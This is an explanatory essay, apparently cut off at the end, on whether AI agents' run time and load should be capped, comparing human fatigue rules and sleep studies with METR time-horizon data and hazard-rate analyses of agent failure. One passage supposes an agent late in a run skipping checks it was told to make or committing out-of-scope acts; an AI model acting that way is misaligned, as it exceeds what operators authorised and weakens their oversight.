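# Should AI agents' working time and task load be limited?

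## What time and load mean for an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text, working in a loop. The model chooses an action, a software tool carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model chooses again, until it stops. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives nearly the same definition. Agents of this kind write software, search the web and run experiments, and a single job can run for hours unsupervised. Some people therefore propose limits on how long an agent may run, or on how much work it may take on at once, much as the law limits the hours of pilots and truck drivers. The comparison holds only if agents become less accurate, or less well behaved, as the hours pass. Whether they do depends partly on what counts as an hour, which can be defined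 in several ways for an agent.

### The agent loop

In an invented example, an online shop charges for shipping twice whenever a customer changes the delivery address. The operator gives an agent the bug report, a copy of the code, and tools to search, open and edit files and run the tests. At the first step, the model outputs a search for the word "shipping". The harness, an ordinary program wrapped around the model, runs the search and adds the result to the end of the model's input text. At the second step, the model receives all of that text again, including the result, and outputs a command to open the checkout file. The agent edits a line at the third step and runs the tests at the fourth, where two fail. At the fifth, it opens another file and finds that the address form also adds the fee. It removes the duplicate at the sixth step and reruns the tests at the seventh. They pass, and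 at the eighth it writes a short account of the fix. Each step is one turn of the loop, usually one call to the model with its tool use. All eight steps, from start to stop, make up a run.

The model's weights, the numbers set in training that it uses to turn input text into output text, stay the same from the first step to the eighth. Each call to the model uses those weights and the text it receives. So if someone gave the text from the fourth hour of a run to a copy of the model that had done no work, each possible next action would be as likely as it was for the original, given the same settings. Unlike a truck driver, the agent would gain nothing from an hour's rest unless someone changed the text or files in the meantime.

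Anything resembling fatigue must therefore come from what changes during a run. The text grows with every step, and the files and systems change too. If the third step in the example had broken the checkout page, the bad line would stay in the file even if someone wiped the text. Many agents also keep notes outside the text and read them back later. Anthropic describes a Claude agent playing a Pokémon game that kept running tallies over thousands of game steps, including how many levels a creature had gained and how far it still had to go.

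A model's context is the text it works from at a given step. Models process text in tokens, chunks of roughly a word or less, and the context window is the largest number of tokens that the context can hold. When a long run outgrows the window, developers have two main options. Compaction replaces the earlier part of the context with a summary so that the same run can continue. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model writes the summary itself, keeping design decisions and unresolved bugs and dropping redundant tool output. It then continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. A later Anthropic engineering post describes the other option, a context reset, in which the harness clears the context entirely and starts a fresh agent with a written handoff, more like a change of shift. Compaction preserves continuity but doesn't let the agent start fresh, while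 the success of a reset depends on the quality of the handoff. Anthropic found that one of its models needed resets where a later one did not.

### Four measures of length

Clock time is the most familiar measure and probably the least informative about the agent. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests what AI systems can do, does not report how long agents take on its tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the figure varies greatly with the company serving the model and the exact setup. Much of a run may also be waiting. In one set of website-design experiments at Anthropic, runs took up to four hours but had only 5 to 15 rounds of revision. A second agent had to click through the live page and write a critique before each new round. A one-hour cap would cut off an agent waiting for a slow test suite, but would let a fast one take a great many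 actions.

The number of steps is more relevant to errors and conduct, since an agent can do something wrong at each one. But steps are uneven, as one may open a file and the next may rewrite it.

Tokens measure the text itself, and here a cap needs a careful definition. Suppose the bug-fixing agent starts with 3,000 tokens of context and every step adds 2,000. The eighth call then takes in 17,000 tokens. But because each call takes in the whole context again, the eight calls together process 80,000. The first number shows how full the context is, and the second is nearer to what the run costs in computation. Doubling the number of steps roughly doubles the first and, once the run is long, roughly quadruples the second. (Compaction breaks this pattern, since it shrinks the context partway through.)

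The last measure is the time a skilled human would need for the same task. The agent's own working time may be quite different. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions and look fewer things up. Press reports of agents that "can work for twelve hours" often refer to tasks that would take a person that long.

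### METR's time horizon

Most such accounts go back to METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR pays experienced professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs an agent on each task six times, up to a token and time limit, and fits a curve to the results. In the standard version the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of human time rises:

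log(p / (1 − p)) = b · (log h − log t)

Here p is the chance that the agent succeeds, t is the time the task takes a human, b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% horizon. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero, so p is one half.

The paper that introduced the measure, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the best models' horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) later re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and the new values mostly fell within the old confidence intervals. The journalist Timothy B. Lee traces the rise on METR's chart from about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. As Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure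 AI performance*, METR's confidence interval for the last value runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set and left too few failures to determine an upper bound. On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

METR has since introduced harder tasks. On 20 November 2026 it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update on public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended work. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but judgment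 lagged. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The 12-hour figure and the 16-hour warning both concern the earlier set of tasks.

Outside statisticians trust the trend more than the individual values. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the calculation to account for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions the straight line in the formula. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty for the AI barely rose between tasks of 2 and 30 human minutes and rose steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute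 horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

METR's time horizons also fit everyday work badly. Its tasks are self-contained and automatically scored, and its human testers know as little about the code as a new hire would. The investor and writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that these horizons far overstate what agents do in practice. From company data, he calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He reads METR's chart as giving Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of 4 hours. His headline gaps, 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google, are wider than these figures imply because he compares the company data with horizons extrapolated from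 a general capability index rather than measured directly. The direction of the gap is still plausible, since METR itself finds that agents do worse on messier tasks.

None of this establishes how long an agent can safely work. A 12-hour horizon means that the agent has even odds of completing a task that would take a person 12 hours. It does not mean that the agent can run for 12 hours, or that its work gets worse after that.

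### Kinds of load

An agent can have a heavy load without having a long task, as an example from METR shows. METR counts solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people or 1,000 separate model calls could share the work. A long task in METR's sense is hard to split up. In debugging a complex system, for example, each fix uncovers problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

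The kind of load those 1,000 problems create depends on how they are divided among contexts. If they all share one context, the agent has to handle many competing tasks and instructions in the same text. If each problem has its own context, that crowding disappears, but the servers that run the model still have to process 1,000 jobs, and some will wait or fail if all of them arrive at once. Rate limits, which restrict the number of requests or actions in a given period, reduce the load on the servers but don't change what each context contains.

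If agents produce 1,000 answers, somebody may have to check them. This load falls on people, who do get tired, and it can grow quickly. In October 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day at list prices, up 62% from the month before, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Spending is only a rough guide to how much output people have to read, but their reading time is unlikely to have risen by 62% as well.

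Pressure is separate from both time and load. An operator may write that the client will leave at noon unless the bug is fixed, or that a failed test means shutdown. This is more text in the model's context, and it can be there from the first step of a very light job, so shortening the run would not remove it.

### Three claims about decline

"Agents degrade over long runs" can mean that longer tasks fail more often, which is well supported. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents succeeded without human help on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. The kind of work mattered more than the length. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

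Such numbers compare different tasks, so they cannot show whether an agent got worse during any one of them. An agent with a steady 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step would finish about 61% of 50-step tasks and 37% of 100-step tasks, even though it was as good at the last step as at the first. Statisticians call the chance of failure at the next step, given no failure so far, the hazard rate. It is constant in this example, and survival models, which estimate hazard rates from data, can test how closely METR's results fit a constant rate. Some failures have little to do with occasional slips. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third, which looks more like missing ability than a decline during the task.

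A stronger claim is that the same agent works worse late in a run than early in it, which would resemble fatigue. Anthropic reports that models tend to lose coherence on lengthy tasks as the context window fills. But the late steps of a job may also be harder, as getting the whole shop to work again is harder than fixing one line. A fair test therefore gives the agent the same task early and late, or the same step with a short context and a long one. If the agent does worse in the late or long-context version, a fresh context may help. If only the length of the task is to blame, stopping the agent early leaves the job unfinished, and a successor would be just as likely to fail at the remaining steps.

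An agent's conduct could also worsen late in a run. It could become more likely to skip a check it was told to make or to commit an out-of-scope act, one whose effect falls outside what the operator authorised. This too would resemble fatigue, but it is easy to confuse with exposure, since a longer run gives more chances for such an act. If the chance of an out-of-scope act stays at 1 in 10,000 per step, a 1,000-step run is about ten times as likely to contain one as a 100-step run, even though the agent's conduct has not changed. Ten 100-step runs would carry the same total risk.

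## What limits on human working hours rest on

The case for limiting human working hours rests on four claims: performance falls the longer people work on a task, rest restores it, tired workers misjudge their own state, and workers or their employers have reasons to continue anyway. Researchers can test each claim on people and, with some adaptation, on agents. A limit is useful only if performance declines, and a break only if rest restores it. The last two claims explain why the limits are compulsory, since people who could tell when they had become unsafe, and who lost nothing by stopping, would stop without a law.

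### Decline and recovery

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth tested how long British military personnel could keep watch. They looked at a clock-like dial whose pointer moved in single steps, and had to report the occasional double step. The longer they watched, the more double steps they missed and the longer they took to notice the rest. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. The task stayed the same throughout, so increasing difficulty cannot explain the decline. Mackworth later found that shorter sessions and breaks improved performance, but so did telling people how they were doing. Limiting working time is therefore not the only remedy, even for a decline caused by time on task.

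The vigilance decrement is also too fast to explain the limits in most laws. In Mackworth's two-hour sessions, most of the drop came in the first half-hour, whereas US truck drivers may drive for 11 hours. Those limits mainly concern a slower decline from lack of sleep. *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery* (2003) describes a study in which 66 volunteers spent 3, 5, 7 or 9 hours in bed each night for a week and had their reactions to a signal timed. In the 3-hour group, lapses (reactions slower than half a second) increased steadily across the seven days.

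*The cumulative cost of additional wakefulness* (Van Dongen et al., 2003) reports a longer experiment, which randomly assigned healthy adults to 4, 6 or 8 hours in bed a night and compared them with people who got no sleep. After 14 nights, the 4-hour group did as badly on tests of vigilance and working memory as people who had missed two nights. Popular accounts often say the same of six-hour nights, because the abstract combines the groups. According to Soon's *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?*, a web article that checks the paper's detailed results, the 6-hour group did as badly as people who had missed one night. In all the groups, lapses increased with the total time a person had spent awake beyond about 16 hours a day. A driver who has slept badly all week therefore starts Friday's shift already impaired, and limiting Friday's hours alone would not prevent that.

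Doctors also perform worse when they lose sleep. *Delinking resident duty hours from patient safety* describes a meta-analysis of 60 sleep-loss studies, covering 959 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 1,028 other people. After less than 30 hours awake, residents' performance on a variety of tests fell by 1.5 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that would put an average doctor in the bottom 7% of rested colleagues. But most of this evidence comes from the laboratory, and slower reactions in a test may or may not lead to patient injuries.

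Accident records are closer to what the law is meant to prevent. *Doctors’ Extended Shifts as Risk to Practitioner and Patient* summarises a 2011 review which found that the risk of an accident is twice as high at around 12 hours of work as at 8. Longer exposure alone cannot explain this, because at a constant hourly risk a 12-hour shift would have only 1.5 times as many accidents as an 8-hour one. The hourly risk doubles whether the finding compares single hours or whole shifts, since a doubling over whole shifts means that the last four hours have as many accidents as the first eight. Some of the rise may come from the time of day, though, because long shifts are more likely to run into the night.

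Different kinds of decline need different kinds of rest. According to the Federal Aviation Administration's *Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements* (2012), which set the current hours for US airline pilots, eight hours of sleep in every 24 sustains most people's performance indefinitely. Someone with a sleep debt needs more than nine hours a night to recover, but does not have to make up every missing hour. Pilots therefore get ten hours off before a duty period, including at least eight hours in which they can sleep. Truck drivers must also take a 30-minute break after eight hours of driving, but the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration's *Hours of Service of Drivers* (2020) allows them to spend it on other work. Such a break from driving may help with attention but does not make up for lost sleep.

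### Misjudgement and incentives

The volunteers in Van Dongen's experiment also rated how sleepy they felt, and their ratings suggested that they were largely unaware of how much their performance had declined. This evidence is indirect, because feeling sleepy is not quite the same as predicting one's own test score. It is still a serious problem for any rule that relies on people to stop when they feel tired. The FAA lists a reduced ability to assess risk among the common symptoms of fatigue, so a tired pilot may misjudge both whether they are tired and how much it matters.

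One response is to have someone else judge whether a worker is too tired. ACGME, the body that accredits US residency programmes, makes colleagues responsible for noticing when a doctor is unfit to work. Its *Common Program Requirements (Residency) including FAQs* (2026) also says that residents at the end of a 24-hour shift should stay where other members of the team can assess their fatigue. The FAA proposed that airlines independently check pilots' fitness for duty, but dropped the idea after concluding that it was too costly or impractical. Pilots still have to stop working if they are not properly rested, and the fixed limit on hours applies even when they fail to notice that they are tired.

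Incentives to keep working are easy to find in aviation and trucking. According to the FAA, US airline crews could work up to 16 hours a day before the 2012 rule, and airlines regularly exceeded the limits by operating some flights under different regulations. Three crew members died when a DC-8 crashed during an attempted three-engine take-off from Kansas City. Investigators found that the airline had repeatedly interrupted the captain's last rest period. The crew had flown a demanding round trip to Europe beforehand, and the usual rest rules didn't apply to the Kansas City flight because it was a ferry flight.

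Truck drivers describe the pressure in terms of pay. "When you're losing money and time, you tend not to care," the driver Maie Lee wrote in a public comment quoted in Land Line's *Truckers to FMCSA*. She was complaining about the limit, which had stopped her an hour from home. Drivers have to finish driving within 14 hours of starting work, and time spent waiting at a loading dock counts toward the 14 hours. Many also complain that electronic logs, which record their time to the minute, encourage speeding. These complaints are not measurements, but the mechanism they describe is plausible because a limit on hours also sets a deadline.

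In October 2026 FMCSA published plans for a trial in which drivers could pause the 14-hour clock for up to three hours, as The Trucker's *Rethinking the clock* reports. The agency had left a similar pause out of its 2020 rule after commenters warned that carriers and customers could pressure drivers to use it for purposes other than rest. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association supports the trial because drivers would feel less stress to "beat the 14-hour clock". But the pause helps tired drivers only if they control when to use it, and in Land Line's *OOIDA backs hours-of-service provisions, but says drivers must be in charge* (2026), the association warns that companies could coerce drivers into using it to cover long waits.

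### The rules in force

The table below lists the main US limits for three occupations. The pilots' figures come from the FAA's rule, eCFR's *Table B to Part 117* and eCFR's *§ 117.23 Cumulative limitations*, and apply to passenger flights without relief pilots. The truck drivers' figures come from FMCSA's *Summary of Hours of Service Regulations*, and the residents' figures come from ACGME.

| | Airline pilots | Truck drivers carrying goods | Medical residents |
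|---|---|---|---|
| Longest stretch | 9 to 14 hours on duty, with 8 or 9 at the controls | 11 hours of driving, within 14 hours of starting work | 24 hours, plus up to 4 for handoffs and education |
| Rest | 10 hours before duty | 10 hours before driving; 30 minutes away from the wheel after 8 hours of driving | 14 hours after a 24-hour shift in the hospital |
| Weekly limit | 60 duty hours in 7 days | No driving after 60 hours on duty in 7 days, or 70 in 8 | 80 hours, averaged over four weeks |
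| Longer limit | 190 duty hours and 100 flight hours in 28 days; 1,000 flight hours in 365 days | None beyond 8 days | One day in seven free, averaged over four weeks |

A medical resident may work a continuous shift nearly twice as long as a pilot's longest duty period. Both need the same amount of sleep, so the limits cannot be based on biology alone. Regulators also weigh how much harm an accident would do, what the limit would cost, and what happens to the work when someone leaves.

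The FAA left cargo pilots out of its compulsory rule, even though they get as tired as passenger pilots, because including them would have cost their airlines a projected $306 million. The agency valued preventing one fatal cargo crash at between $20 million and $33 million, so the rule would have had to prevent roughly ten to fifteen crashes to pay for itself. The exact number of hours can be just as hard to justify. Before its 2011 rule, FMCSA favoured cutting truckers' driving limit to 10 hours, but it left the limit unchanged because it could not definitively show that 10 was justified.

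The pilots' rule most closely fits the causes of fatigue. A pilot who starts between 7 a.m. and noon may be on duty for 14 hours if the day contains one or two flights, but only 11.5 if it contains seven or more. The FAA reduces the hours because every extra flight adds a take-off and a landing, the most demanding and dangerous parts of flying. A pilot who starts between midnight and 4 a.m. is limited to 9 hours, however few flights there are. The rule therefore treats time and load as separate causes of error and lets a lighter load offset longer hours. The ACGME requires "manageable patient care responsibilities" for residents, but its common rules set no number of patients and leave the details to each specialty.

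### When hospitals shortened the shifts

Hospitals have produced the best experiments on whether limits work, but the results are much less clear-cut than those of the sleep studies. In the US, a patient named Libby Zion died in New York in 1984, and her case became a symbol of the harm tired junior doctors could do. Her death led to an inquiry and eventually to limits on shifts. The national 80-hour week took effect on 1 July 2003, as *New graduate standards limit residents’ hours* (2003) reported.

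In 2004 Landrigan and colleagues published a randomised trial comparing shifts of up to 30 hours with shifts of up to 16 for interns (first-year residents) in intensive care. Interns worked 77 to 81 hours a week on the long schedule and 63 on the short one, according to *The effects of resident work hours on well‐being, performance, and education*. On the long schedule they made significantly more serious errors and had significantly more attentional failures, which the researchers detected with sleep-monitoring equipment. The trial was too small to establish whether more patients came to harm, although *Impact of Extended-Duration Shifts on Medical Errors, Adverse Events, and Attentional Failures* notes a trend in that direction. More errors don't always lead to more harm, because colleagues catch many mistakes before they reach a patient.

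Two much larger trials then compared whole training programmes. FIRST, published in 2016, covered general surgery, and iCOMPARE, which reported patient outcomes in 2019, covered internal medicine. Both kept the 80-hour week but let some programmes waive the limits on individual shifts. Neither found that patients did worse in the programmes with longer shifts. *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency on patients* reports that Basner and colleagues, who studied sleep within iCOMPARE, found no difference in chronic sleep loss, sleepiness or alertness between residents on shorter and longer shifts. The similar sleep may explain much of the similarity in patient outcomes. If weekly hours stay the same, a resident who works through one night can catch up on sleep another night, so longer shifts need not reduce total sleep. The trials don't show that the 80-hour limit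 is unnecessary, because they never removed it.

Smaller studies have mixed results. Emergency doctors showed cognitive changes after a 24-hour shift but not after a 14-hour night shift, and one trial found fewer attentional failures among paediatric residents who worked shorter shifts. Another trial compared 12-, 16- and 24-hour schedules in intensive care and found no difference in adverse events or residents' well-being. *Hospital at night*, an article on organising night cover, concludes that people are more tired on longer shifts but do not necessarily perform worse. Many workers prefer long shifts because they get longer rests in between.

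The ROSTERS trial, published in 2020, is the most difficult one for supporters of shorter shifts. It compared residents' work in the same group of children's intensive care units under two schedules, one with long shifts and one with a 16-hour maximum. Residents made 1.53 times as many serious errors on the schedule with shorter shifts. But each resident had more patients on that schedule, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the number of patients per doctor. *Formal guidelines from an expert panel*, a set of French recommendations on staffing intensive care, reports both findings.

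The adjustment estimates what would have happened with equal numbers of patients, which the hospitals didn't have, so it doesn't show that the shorter shifts were harmless. When a hospital shortens shifts without hiring more doctors, its doctors have a heavier load, and its patients are affected by both changes. The heavier load is a plausible but unproven cause, since nobody assigned the number of patients at random.

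The arithmetic is unforgiving. Suppose a hospital cut its residents' weeks by as much as in Landrigan's trial, from about 79 hours to 63, while keeping the same patients and the same staff. Every hour on duty would have to cover about 25% more work. ACGME calls this work compression, and warns programme directors to monitor it. Shorter shifts also mean more handoffs. If one doctor at a time covers a ward, 24-hour shifts require one handoff a day and 12-hour shifts require two, so a patient who stays five days goes through about ten instead of five. At each one, the departing doctor has to pass on what matters, and the new one has to understand it. (Agents that pass work to a successor have a similar problem.)

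ACGME's current rules allow residents to stay for up to four hours after a 24-hour shift to hand over their patients safely, but programmes may not give them new patient care during that time. A resident may also choose to stay with a single severely ill or unstable patient, as long as the extra hours count towards the 80-hour weekly limit. These exceptions allow some extra fatigue because stopping at a fixed time can be dangerous too.

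### What an agent would have to show

To justify a similar limit for agents, researchers would first have to show that an agent's hazard rate rises during a run. Mackworth's method is well suited to this. Researchers could insert the same small check at steps 10, 100 and 1,000, such as finding a planted error in a file of fixed length, and count how often the agent misses it. They would also need to know where any rise begins, because a rise that starts after 5,000 steps would give no reason to stop at 500.

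Since an idle hour does nothing for an agent, the nearest equivalent of rest is a change a developer makes to its context, such as compaction or a reset. Sleep researchers measure recovery by varying how long people spend in bed. In *Neurobehavioral dynamics following chronic sleep restriction* (2010), for example, 142 adults spent five nights with 4 hours in bed, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to between 0 and 10 hours for one night. The same design would be cleaner with agents because, unlike volunteers, they can be copied. An experimenter could pause a run, make identical copies of it, including its files, and let each copy continue with a different amount of its context removed. If the copies with less context did no better than the one that kept everything, removing context would not count as rest.

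To test whether agents misjudge their own state, the researchers could ask the agent before each check how likely it is to succeed, then compare its estimates with its results. If an agent gave itself a 90% chance throughout while its success rate fell from 90% to 60%, it would resemble the volunteers who did not notice their impairment. If its estimates fell along with its results, the operator could use them to decide when to stop, and a fixed cap would be much less useful.

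Agents lose no wages by stopping, but their operators may lose something. A company that has paid for six hours of computation may prefer to buy a seventh rather than leave the job unfinished. A developer may also have trained the agent to keep trying until a test passes. Runs that continue after a measurable decline in performance, even though somebody could have stopped them, would be evidence of such pressures. An operator who sees the decline and bears all the resulting losses already has a good reason to set a limit without an outside rule.

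Based on the hospital trials, a study of capped agents would also have to give the capped and uncapped groups the same total work, and count errors made by the agents that take over as well as those made before the cap. Otherwise a cap could seem to reduce errors only because the capped agent did less, while the rest of the job passed to another agent with more to do and less knowledge of what had already happened.

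## Why longer tasks fail more often

As the agent with a steady 1% chance of a fatal mistake per step illustrates, longer tasks can fail more often without any decline during a run. In the general form of that model, each step succeeds with the same probability r, a single failure ruins the task, and success at one step makes no difference to the next. The agent then completes two steps with probability r × r, and H steps with probability

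r^H

Small differences in r matter a great deal when H is large. Raising r from 99% to 99.9% raises the success rate on 100-step tasks from 37% to 90%. A 50% chance of success requires an r of about 99.3% for 100 steps and about 99.93% for 1,000 steps, so a task with ten times as many steps requires an error rate about one-tenth as high.

Real agents break these assumptions. In the online-shop example, two tests failed at the fourth step, and the agent read the results and fixed the cause. So r should count only the mistakes that the agent never repairs, and nobody can identify those from the step alone. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, treats independent errors as a useful baseline rather than a confirmed law. It suggests that long runs tend to either end well or go completely wrong, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict which.

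### Ord's half-life

METR's tasks come with human times rather than a fixed number of steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, therefore applied the same idea to minutes. He assumed a constant hazard rate for every minute that a person would need, whatever the agent's own speed. If T is the agent's 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes is

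S(t) = 0.5^(t/T)

If an agent has a 50% chance of completing a task of length T, that chance halves with each additional T, just as half of what remains of a radioactive sample decays in each half-life. Doubling a task's length therefore squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't necessarily do two days' work.

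Ord drew this curve over METR's results for six agents and judged that it fitted about as well as METR's own curve, although it has one adjustable number instead of two. If the curve is right, the 80% horizon should be 0.32T, since ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. That ratio is about 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But the first version of METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), puts 80% horizons at roughly a fifth of the 50% ones.

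People depart more clearly from the curve that a constant hazard rate would produce. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard rate, their success rate would have fallen to about 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%.

### Hamilton's Weibull fit

In a blog post, Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, which has a second adjustable number for how the hazard rate changes. Written in terms of the 50% horizon, it is

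S(t) = 0.5^((t/T)^k)

When k is 1, the hazard rate is constant, as in Ord's half-life model. When k is below 1, the hazard rate falls as t grows, and when k is above 1 it rises, as it does for a car part that wears out. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model he tested. He estimated it at between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest models and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted the result in February 2026, writing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate. He put their k at about 0.6.

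The table below works out what each value of k implies.

| | k = 1 (constant rate) | k = 0.6 (agents) | k = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at half the 50% horizon | 71% | 63% | 58% |
| Success at twice the horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Success at eight times the horizon | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |
| 80% horizon | 0.32T | 0.15T | 0.05T |

With a lower k, an agent succeeds more often than Ord's original model predicts on tasks longer than its horizon, and less often on shorter tasks. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the 80% horizon drops from 3.9 hours to 1.8, or from 0.32 of the 50% horizon to 0.15. METR's overall ratio of about a fifth lies between the two.

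At higher standards of reliability, the estimated horizon depends far more on the choice of curve than on the measurements. The same agent would have a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes with k = 1 and 37 seconds with k = 0.6. Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon a twentieth as long as METR's curve. Yet the two curves fit the data about equally well, with each fitting better for seven of the language models in Hamilton's analysis. Anyone who wanted to limit agents to tasks they complete 99% of the time could not determine that limit from METR's data.

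### Neither tiring nor warming up

METR's success curve compares different tasks and does not include when in a run the agent failed. It would look the same whether an agent that failed a four-hour task went wrong in its first minute or its last. The curve therefore cannot show whether Hamilton was right to take the values below 1 to mean that models "get better over time". If they do, an agent's later hours would be its safest, and stopping it early would be a mistake.

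A mix of easy and hard tasks is enough to make the average hazard rate fall over time. Suppose an agent starts 100 hard tasks and 100 easy ones, all of them very long. Its hazard rate is always 1.0 an hour on the hard tasks, a 63% chance of failing in any given hour, and always 0.1 an hour on the easy ones. At the start, the average rate is 0.55. After three hours, about 5 of the hard runs and 74 of the easy ones are still going, so the average among them is about 0.16. The average has fallen by more than two-thirds because most of the hard runs have failed, although the agent has not improved at either kind of task.

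Ord had warned of this effect in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Hamilton also points out that length and difficulty are almost the same thing in METR's data, so a fit can't separate their effects.

Mixing tasks can just as easily hide a hazard rate that rises within each task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the same success curve can come from tasks with falling, constant or rising hazard rates, and draws one curve that fits a k of 0.8, 1 or 2 within each task. In Zhao's model, the k that Hamilton fitted to the whole set of tasks is only a lower limit on the k within them. A fitted value of 0.6 therefore rules out a hazard rate that falls even more steeply within tasks, but the rate could still be falling, constant or rising.

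### Splitting the job

The reason longer tasks fail more often determines whether a shorter shift would help. For example, an operator might have a job that would take a person eight hours, and an agent with a four-hour horizon. The operator could let one agent do the whole job, or stop it halfway and give the second half to a fresh copy. This example assumes the handoff loses nothing.

Under a constant hazard rate, the split makes no difference. Each half has a 50% chance of success, so both succeed 25% of the time, exactly as often as one agent working straight through. The fresh copy is no better than the agent it replaces. If the rate really fell during a run, with k = 0.6, one agent would succeed 35% of the time and the split would cut that to 25%. If the rate rose, with k = 2, one agent would succeed only 6% of the time and the split would raise that to 25%. (This also assumes that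 the rise comes from the length of the run and not from a harder second half.)

A check helps in all three cases. At the constant rate, adding a perfect test at the end of each half, with one retry if the half fails, raises success to 75% for each half and 56% for the whole job. Checking only at the end, and redoing the whole job once if necessary, gives 44% and takes about 14 hours of work on average (in human time), compared with 10.5. Checking each quarter, with one retry for each, raises success to 70%. The improvement comes from finding the failure and trying again, and the same agent could do the retry if it could return to the state it was in before the mistake.

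Real checks are less reliable than this. If the test catches only half the failures, the 56% drops to 39%. The calculations also assume that a second attempt has the same chance of success as the first. That is too optimistic when the agent lacks a necessary ability, as GPT-5 seemed to on the METR tasks it failed every time.

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how well six current models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, could find the first mistake in records of real runs. The best found it in 27% of software-engineering runs and 32% of computer-use runs. Checking whether a run had failed at all was easier, but every model was biased towards either false alarms or missed failures. The researchers then trained a much smaller model, Scout, to check runs. When Scout chose among several complete runs of the same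 task, success rose from 82% to 90% on a set of terminal tasks, but only from 76% to 78% on a set of software bugs. An imperfect check can therefore still be useful, but how useful depends heavily on the task.

### What repeated runs add

Zhao used a similar comparison to look for a rising hazard rate in METR's data. If an agent with a constant hazard rate attempts a four-hour task in two separate runs, both runs succeed as often as one run does on an eight-hour task of the same kind. If the rate rises during a run, both succeed more often than that, because neither run reaches the later hours, when the hazard rate is higher. For GPT-5, two runs of a task both succeeded about as often as one run did on a task 1.2 times as long, whereas with a constant rate the longer task would have to be twice as long.

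In METR's earlier data release, the five strongest models all showed a rising rate, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches, which are less likely to share a technical fault. The later release, which had more tasks, gave weaker results. Zhao could make the same comparison for five models, and three of them showed a rising rate. When Zhao used all pairs of runs but only the tasks that METR had timed people doing, none of ten models showed a rising rate. No model in either release showed a clearly falling rate.

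This is the best statistical evidence that agents get worse as they work, but it has another explanation. Difficulty may grow faster than the time a task takes a person, so that an eight-hour task is more than twice as hard for an agent as a four-hour one from the first step. Zhao's method would also give a steeply rising rate, although no run got worse, if an agent lacked the abilities some tasks need, so that it always failed those tasks and always completed the others. Zhao cites a finding by Fithian and a co-author that the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent.

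Zhao acknowledges that METR's data cannot settle the matter and proposes testing agents on shorter and longer versions of the same task. Zhao is the analysis's only author and used AI assistants for much of the mathematics. The analysis also depends on assumptions that the data can't verify, such as that the mix of easy and hard tasks stays the same at every length.

### Where errors fall within a run

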